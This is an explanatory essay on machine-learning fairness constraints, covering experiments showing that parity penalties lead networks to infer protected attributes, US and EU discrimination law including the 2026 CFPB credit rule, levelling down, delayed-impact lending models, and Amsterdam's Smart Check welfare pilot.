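A neural network has no single weight on "hair length" to inspect, so in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network's internal state reveals the protected attribute. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. From nine of these labels they made 72 tasks. In each task, the network predicted one label, such as whether the person is attractive, and a second label, such as sex, was the protected attribute.

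For each task, the researchers trained 12 networks with different penalty weights, starting at zero. The penalty was the square of the difference between the two groups' average scores. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the last layer, which summarises each photograph in 2,048 numbers. The network's decision is a weighted sum of these numbers.

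A heavier penalty usually made the group easier to predict, whereas it should have made the group harder to predict if the penalty worked by removing information about it. The relationship was positive in 71 of the 72 tasks and statistically significant in 62. In the task that combined attractiveness and sex, the accuracy of predicting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. Lohaus and colleagues found a similar pattern when they massaged the training labels instead of adding a penalty.

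Menon and Williamson's formula explains this result, since a network that can distinguish the groups can close the gap while losing less accuracy. But being able to predict sex from the last layer does not prove that the decision depends on sex, so Lohaus and colleagues needed another experiment to test that.

### A second output that predicts the group

They built a network that uses the group openly. It has two outputs, both calculated from the same last layer. One output, f, predicts the label. The other, g, predicts the protected attribute and is usually close to 0 or 1. After training, they combined the two outputs into

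F = f + a₁g + a₂,

and accepted everyone with a positive F. They chose the numbers a₁ and a₂ by searching for the most accurate combination that kept the gap below a set limit.

If g is exactly 0 or 1, this amounts to a separate threshold for each group. With a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = −0.3, people with g = 0 need an f above 0.3, while people with g = 1 need only an f above −0.5. Because f and g are both weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers, F is one too. A developer can therefore combine the two sets of weights into an ordinary single-output network whose structure would not show that it contains a group predictor.

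Lohaus and colleagues compared the combined network with other methods on eight tasks with sex as the protected attribute. The network met the required 80% reduction in the gap on all eight tasks, while massaging met it on four and the penalty on one. The network's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the accuracy achieved with thresholds that used each person's recorded sex.

Lohaus and colleagues then tried to imitate the penalised networks with f and g. On the attractiveness task, a suitable choice of a₁ and a₂ reproduced a penalised network's decisions about as closely as retraining that network from a different random starting point. They could also recover an ordinary network's decisions by subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as shifting the threshold according to a person's apparent sex.

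Finally, they replaced each person's g in the imitation with the median value for the other sex. For the networks with the smallest gaps, this changed the decision for up to 30% of people, whereas retraining with a new random start changed it for about 7%. On a task where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, the changes were too few to distinguish from this random variation. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that some people probably received a different decision because of their sex, but that one cannot confidently say which people.

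These results come from photographs of faces, which reveal sex almost perfectly, whereas most tables of loan or job applications reveal less. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that try to remove group information from the last layer, and they do not expect those methods to behave the same way. But adversarial training does not necessarily remove that information. If the adversary receives only the final score, the classifier can still use the group to calculate that score, as the classifier in Zhang and colleagues' artificial example did.

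How a constrained classifier treats people depends on how well its features predict group membership. If they predict it almost perfectly, the classifier can come close to using a separate threshold for each group. With weaker proxies, it may instead favour people who resemble typical members of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

### Two doctrines in conflict

An employer whose hiring model accepts far fewer black applicants than white ones may be liable for disparate impact, which gives it a legal reason to narrow the gap. But the law on disparate treatment limits how it can do so. Since 1991, Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, has prohibited different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests. This applies even when the employer is trying to help a disadvantaged group, so it rules out group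 thresholds for hiring tests.

The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam (the results later became one of the data sets in Friedler and colleagues' comparison). White candidates did much better than black candidates, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

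Training under a parity constraint resembles designing a test more than discarding its results, because the developer uses group data in advance and the finished classifier then applies one formula to everybody. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it settles the legal question. If the other features fully reveal a person's group, a classifier can infer the group and use it without being given it. They see no reason for a court to treat that classifier more leniently than one that takes the group as an input.

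### Using the attribute only in training

Legal scholars disagree about when using protected attributes counts as disparate treatment. Kroll and colleagues (2017) argued that a decision system should not use protected attributes as inputs, but that using them in training is less likely to count as disparate treatment than adjusting scores afterwards. They considered it safest to build non-discrimination into an algorithm from the start. Hellman (2020) argued that disparate treatment depends on intent, so using a protected attribute can sometimes be acceptable even when the decision is made.

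Bent (2019) took a stricter view of training, arguing that a developer who combines racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, whatever inputs the finished classifier receives. Bent also proposed comparing a model trained with the constraint to one trained without it, and treating every decision that changes as evidence of different treatment.

Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's. They reject Bent's comparison because retraining a network with the same objective also alters many decisions. A court would need evidence of a systematic shift across many people. But they think Kroll's defence works only while nobody knows how the model reaches its decisions, and their experiment with two outputs provides some of that knowledge.

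Lohaus and colleagues argue that inferring someone's race or sex from a photograph is legally no different from reading it on a form. American courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as evidence that an employer systematically treated people better than the plaintiff when they differed only in a protected characteristic. Lohaus and colleagues treat two people as similarly situated if an ordinary classifier gives them the same score. Under some parity penalties, the trained classifier accepts one of them and refuses the other because of their apparent group.

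A defendant could answer that the ordinary classifier's score is unreliable. Suppose managers turned down capable women for years and a classifier learned from their decisions. A woman and a man with the same score are not similarly situated, because her score reflects the managers' prejudice as well as her qualifications. On this view, the constraint corrects a faulty measurement. Lohaus and colleagues accept that this defence could succeed, but only in narrow circumstances. The employer would have to argue that its own records were biased, which could be awkward if rejected applicants were also suing over those decisions.

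The choice of fairness measure may matter too. Lohaus and colleagues tested only demographic parity. They think many constraints on error rates need not amount to disparate treatment, because these aim to make a classifier work equally well for each group. But they consider demographic parity risky under current American law, especially when the original gap is large and the developer tries to remove most of it. They call for legislation that explicitly permits such methods.

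Lipton and colleagues prefer that decision makers openly set different thresholds for different groups where the law allows it. This keeps the ranking within each group, and a developer can set the thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group is made worse off. Policymakers can also understand a difference between two thresholds more easily than a penalty weight. But some people would regard such thresholds as discrimination, and Lipton and colleagues accept that judging a particular case requires knowing its history.

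### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Disparate-impact law also requires decision makers to consider alternatives. A lender that shows a practice serves a legitimate business need can still lose if another practice would serve that need equally well with less disparity. The federal rules on credit included a version of this test until 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it. The old wording appears in the rule that replaced it, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

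The obvious alternative to a classifier is another classifier. Höltgen and Oliver's work on model multiplicity shows that models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different gaps between groups. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues infer that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. They propose that the law require companies to make a reasonable search for one before using a model in areas such as credit, housing and employment.

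Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that finds the linear classifier with the smallest disparity at a given level of performance, or proves that no better one exists. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so a lender might still find a better model of another kind.

A lender can use group data more cautiously by searching among ordinary models than by training one with a parity penalty. Suppose it trains 50 models with different features and settings, measures each one's gap and picks one with a small gap from among the most accurate. Group data then affects which model the lender chooses but not how any of them was trained, so training never rewards a model for finding proxies. This approach fits the *Ricci* decision's allowance for designing a fair test better than a parity penalty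 does. But critics of disparate-impact law object to any choice made because of its racial results, including the lender's choice of model here.

The test also leaves open how close in performance the alternative has to be, and the old credit rule set no figure. If the lender's present model has an error rate of 18% and a gap of 20 points, a model with an error rate of 18.2% and a gap of 12 points might or might not serve the business need "as well".

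A lender that picks the model with the smallest measured gap will also tend to underestimate that model's true gap. Suppose all 50 models have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The chosen model will then appear to have a gap of about 5.5 points by chance. Measurements on the same test data share some of their error, which makes the effect smaller, but the lender should still measure the chosen model again on new data.

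### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order could not repeal any statute, but agencies began to change their own rules and enforcement.

The CFPB published a new credit rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not prohibit neutral practices merely because they have unequal effects (disparate impact). The agency relies mainly on the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable"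 a home because of race. The ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no reference to consequences in those words.

For almost fifty years, federal regulators had read the statute differently. They relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, including a Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives these reports little weight because Congress enacted the statute, not the reports. It also argues that liability for unequal effects pushes lenders to consider race when setting policies and may discourage them from using AI to expand access to credit.

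The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Some opponents argued that "on the basis of" covers effects, since the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. Others pointed out that the ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intentional conduct can itself vary in degree.

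The opponents' best textual argument comes from another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this section covers disparate impact, even though it forbids discrimination "because of" race and has no wording about effects. The CFPB replies that this section is different because it includes an exemption for property appraisers, which would be unnecessary if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The ECOA has no comparable exemption. The CFPB's distinction is reasonable, but the two prohibitions are worded similarly enough that a court could reject it, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts do not have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

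Commenters also objected that intentional discrimination is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. A lender that trains a model on old records may have no discriminatory intent, even if the model reproduces the discrimination in those records. The CFPB answered that proxies remain unlawful when a lender uses them to discriminate, but this does not cover unintended effects of proxies, such as the redlining effect that Kamiran and Calders found.

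The new rule may increase the legal risk of training for parity. It prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. A lender that adds a parity constraint intends to raise one group's approval rate, and the hair-length experiment shows that the constraint can do this through a proxy. The rule does not mention fairness constraints, so it is unclear whether courts would apply this wording to them.

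Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race from other data to test their models for discrimination. The agency declined to add this to the rule because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also gave up disparate-impact claims. It argued that Congress had never authorised it to bring them under the ECOA or its general consumer-protection powers. It will still pursue disparate treatment in credit. The housing and justice departments have taken similar steps, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

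Federal agencies have also restricted programmes that openly favour disadvantaged borrowers. The ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs", which can lend to groups who would otherwise be refused credit or charged more. The CFPB's rule imposes new conditions on the programmes that for-profit lenders run. On 25 August 2026 seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to set up such programmes, according to NCUA (2026), the federal regulator of credit unions.

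The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the CFPB's rule. Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the groups that represent them, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that they filed in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the rule's changes on disparate impact and special purpose programmes, and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Theirs is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

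### Housing, jobs and state law

The retreat by federal agencies does not change the statutes on housing and employment. A developer's position therefore depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Federal law on disparate impact |
|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII covers it, as the Supreme Court held in 1971 |
| Housing and mortgages | The Fair Housing Act covers it, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 |
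| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | The ECOA does not cover it under the CFPB's rule, which faces two lawsuits |

Federal agencies may no longer bring many of these cases, but private plaintiffs and states still can. For this reason, some banks may hardly change their compliance programmes, as one comment to the CFPB predicted. A mortgage lender still has to consider whether its model has an unjustified disparate impact, even though the CFPB no longer requires this under the ECOA.

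Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement of lending and housing discrimination law (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That claim is too broad if a lender can find a less discriminatory model without using race to train it. But if the only way to narrow the disparity is a constraint that makes the model infer race, the association has a stronger case.

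### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives organisations more freedom than American law to correct indirect discrimination. The directive also allows member states to take measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men for jobs in which women were under-represented. A classifier that automatically applied a lower threshold to one group could face a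 similar objection. Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not settle whether the resulting classifier may treat groups differently.

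## Do the constraints help the people they are meant to protect?

A classifier can satisfy a parity constraint without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group, because the constraint limits only the gap between groups. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. Lowering the rate in A to 70% closes the gap, but the model then misses three times as many cancers in A as before and detects no more in B.

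Philosophers call it levelling down when equality is achieved by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often do this by default. A parity constraint requires two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be, so training leads to whatever level reduces accuracy least. This usually changes borderline decisions in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other.

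Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular software libraries, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, one using the reductions method and the other reweighing. In both, part of the gap closed because the advantaged group's rate fell. A developer could easily miss this, since fairness reports tend to give the gap but not each group's rate.

### Networks that get worse for everyone

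Fairness constraints can make large neural networks less accurate even for the disadvantaged group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested parity penalties, adversarial training, oversampling and several other methods on the CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. On average across 13 prediction tasks, every existing method made the network less accurate for both men and women. The gaps in error rates narrowed because accuracy fell more for the better-served group.

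Their explanation starts from the fact that a large network makes almost no errors on its training photographs, which leaves a fairness penalty almost nothing to equalise. Cherepanova and colleagues also studied this problem. But a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are the same for every group, so almost anything that damages a network can narrow the gap in error rates between groups.

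Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its accuracy for the worst-served group, and collecting more data on that group. Where more data could not be collected, they generated synthetic photographs by blending similar faces with the same label, mostly for the group with the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 real training photographs, this raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. It also widened the gap in true positive rates from 23 percentage points to 25, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the method.

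That gain is tiny. The method had a larger effect when it was trained on 160,000 photographs, with people divided into four groups by sex and by whether they had the attribute being predicted. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 62% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Here the disadvantaged group gained while other groups lost accuracy, which is the trade-off people usually expect from a fairness method.

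### Minimum rates and scarce places

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms some people and directly benefits nobody. Only a strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake whatever it does to people's lives, would count it as an improvement. Levelling down can also insult the group it is supposed to help. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld Jackson, Mississippi's decision to close its public pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had shown that it would rather close its pools than let them swim together.

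One proposal is to replace parity with a minimum rate for every group. The earlier lending example shows the difference. In that example, chances of repaying range from 20% to 100% in group A and from 0% to 60% in group B.

| Policy | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 62% | 17% | 28.5% |
| Demographic parity | 43% | 43% | 32.1% |
| Minimum rate of 43% | 62% | 43% | 30.6% |
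| Minimum rate of 62% | 62% | 62% | 34.8% |

Demographic parity and the 43% minimum lead the bank to lend to the same people in B. The only difference is that parity also makes the bank refuse more people in A, which increases its errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in census income data, although they measured it only on the training set. They could raise women's rate of positive decisions to the level it reached under demographic parity without changing any decisions about men. Raising it to the men's original rate reduced accuracy more, as in the last row.

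Zietlow and colleagues prefer to measure the error rate of the worst-served group, which addresses a different complaint. Without a constraint, the bank is wrong about 29% of A and 28% of B. No policy can lower the error rate in A, so minimising the worst group's error leaves the bank accepting 62% of A and 17% of B. The measure suits medical tests better than loans, because patients want an accurate result, while loan applicants want to be approved.

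A minimum rate also depends on the bank being able to make more loans. Without a constraint it lends to 40% of all applicants, and if it has no money for more, B can gain only if A loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality may then require taking something away. Few colleges could afford to fund every women's team as generously as their leading men's teams, for example, so equal funding means cutting the men's budgets. Relative standing also matters because the value of a degree depends partly on how many competitors have one, so a group whose admission rate rises can still fall behind.

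Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that scarcity often justifies levelling down by a classifier, because a classifier usually has no information about how many places are available. Scarcity also does not justify missing cancers in one group, unless follow-up scans are in short supply.

### When a loan harms the borrower

In the last row of the table, the bank lends to some people who have only a 23% chance of repaying. Most of them will default, so it is a mistake to count these loans as a benefit to group B.

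Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying and falls by 150 after defaulting. For someone with a chance p of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive if p is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a chance of 80%. Without a constraint, it therefore lends only to people who can expect their scores to rise. It refuses people with chances between 67% and 80%, although they too would gain on average. A constraint helps if it makes the bank lend to these people, and does harm if it makes the bank go much further.

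Suppose that in group B, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance, 32% have a 50% chance and 28% have a 30% chance. In group A, 92% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. Without a constraint, the bank accepts 92% of A and 20% of B, and the average score in B rises by 10.5 points. Under demographic parity, the most profitable acceptance rate depends on the size of group B.

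| B's share of applicants | Accepted in both groups | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 1/6 to 1/4 | 72% | 0 |
| Less than 1/6 | 92% | −16.5 |

If B is the majority, the bank complies by refusing most of A, and B is no better off. If B is somewhat smaller, parity leads the bank to make new loans to people who benefit from them. If B is a small minority, the bank would rather lose money on B than turn away its profitable customers in A, so it lends to almost everyone. The gains of borrowers who repay then no longer make up for the losses of those who default.

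Equal opportunity can be less harmful than demographic parity. If B makes up 12% of applicants, equal opportunity leads the bank to accept 72% of B, which leaves B's average score unchanged, while demographic parity leads it to accept 92%. The people in B who would repay are concentrated among those with better prospects, so the bank needs fewer loans to reach a given true positive rate than to reach the same acceptance rate.

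Liu and colleagues proved that neither measure is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to B below the unconstrained level. This happens if the likely repayers in B are so easy to identify that the unconstrained bank already accepts a larger share of them than of the repayers in A. In their model, demographic parity cannot reduce lending to B as long as the unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of B than of A.

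"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a population that was 18% black and 82% white. It counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black people. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on that average as unconstrained lending, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious and none of the three policies lowered the average.

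The repayment rates come from real data, but Liu and colleagues chose the gains and losses in credit score themselves. The model also covers only one decision per person and treats a refusal as having no effect on them. Someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job, and if such harms are common, the model underestimates the benefit of lending to more people.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that can predict how loans affect borrowers should maximise the average score change in B while limiting how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would accept the 40% of B with at least a 70% chance of repaying, if it could afford to, regardless of the group's size.

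Later researchers have built such effects into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability that it returns a classifier with unfair long-term effects. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods estimate these effects from the outcomes of earlier decisions. A lender without records of those outcomes would have to collect them first.

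### When a stricter constraint hurts both groups

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) examines whether tightening a fairness constraint helps anyone. It measures a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision. The classifier is a linear support vector machine trained under Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint.

Hu and Chen prove that a stricter fairness limit can leave both groups with fewer positive decisions and also make the classifier fit the data less well. For example, acceptance rates might fall from 50% to 35% in group A and from 30% to 28% in group B, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 7. Within some ranges, tightening the limit changes the classifier's formula and worsens the fit without changing anybody's decision. When they tightened the limit on census income data, neither men's nor women's acceptance rates moved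 steadily in one direction, and some stricter limits were worse for both sexes than looser ones.

This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' proof that demographic parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group, because the bank in their model sets the best threshold for each group separately, while Hu and Chen's classifier has to apply one linear formula to everybody. The covariance constraint also controls acceptance rates only indirectly. Hu and Chen say that their result extends to many other surrogate constraints.

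They conclude that developers should ask who benefits before preferring a smaller gap. Their measure only partly shows who benefits, because it counts every positive decision as a gain, even a loan that ends in default. They also show that any classifier's decisions match those of some planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare. One can therefore calculate whose welfare a classifier's decisions implicitly weight most, given an assumption about how much each person would gain.

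### How risk varies within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to any use of error rates as a measure of fairness, because these rates depend on how risk varies within each group as well as on how the decision maker treats people.

Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. In group A, half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 60% risk. In group B, half have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. The court detains half of each group and treats people with the same risk alike. Yet it detains 31% of the people in A who would not reoffend, and 10% of those in B.

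The false positive rate is higher in A because the people detained there are closer to the threshold, so more of them would not have reoffended. To equalise the rates, the court would have to release some people in A with a risk of 60% or detain some people in B with a risk of 10%. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An average over everyone is a poor measure of the standard applied to people at the margin.

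*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) builds on this work by measuring how far a classifier departs from applying a single risk threshold to everyone. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, more accurate classifiers depart less from it, within a certain margin. A parity constraint that lowers accuracy may therefore make this kind of unfairness worse.

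The main reply is that the risk estimates may be biased. If police arrest members of A more readily for the same conduct, their estimated risk might be 60% when their true risk is 45%. The court would then detain people whose true risk is below its threshold, and treating equal scores equally would be unfair.

Liu and colleagues show that this kind of error strengthens the case for a constraint in lending. If a bank underestimates how often members of B repay, it lends them too little, so a constraint helps in more situations. In the lending example above, suppose the people in B whom the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying actually repay 70% of the time. Accepting 72% of B then raises the group's average score by 14.4 points instead of leaving it unchanged.

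Biased records also distort the error rates that a constraint equalises. In the court example, the false positive rates come from the same arrest records as the risk scores. Training under equal opportunity can correct only some kinds of biased labels. Suspect data are a good reason to distrust a single threshold, but they do not show that equal error rates would be fairer.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

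Little of this evidence comes from classifiers in use. Zafar and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Cruz and Hardt all ran their tests on existing records, which cannot show how people fare after a decision. Austria's model for sorting job seekers was not yet in use by 2025, but Amsterdam tried a model on real welfare applicants after changing its training data to reduce bias. Guo and Geiger (2025) brought the Amsterdam case to wide attention in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

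The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. A flag did not mean a refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatic.

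Smart Check used 15 features, none of which recorded sex, ethnicity or other protected attributes. The city trained it on past investigations. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

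| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation worthy". With base rates that far apart, the measures could not all be equal across the two groups. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

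It first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Human caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

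The city then reweighed the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. On the same test applications, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the city had balanced the data only by nationality. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after the reweighing.

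From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighed model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had chosen.

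Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where problem cases were so common. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have fixed the reversed bias, whose cause remains unclear. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, or the reweighing may have corrected a pattern specific to past investigations.

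The pilot is also a weak test of whether reweighing helped. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city had no applicants screened the old way for comparison, and it did not run the original model alongside the reweighed one. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Amsterdam reweighed its training data once and did not constrain the model's decisions, so the case provides little evidence of how a constrained classifier would have performed.

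In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. Lighthouse Reports attributes this to the pilot's results, but according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on its chosen measures and the city council had concerns about it. The Participatieraad, an advisory body representing the people most affected, had raised similar concerns, warning about bias and the use of personal data. Those involved also disagreed about the idea itself. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, saw a chance to remove bias from the welfare system, while a critic saw "unfixable problems" in using such an algorithm on real people.
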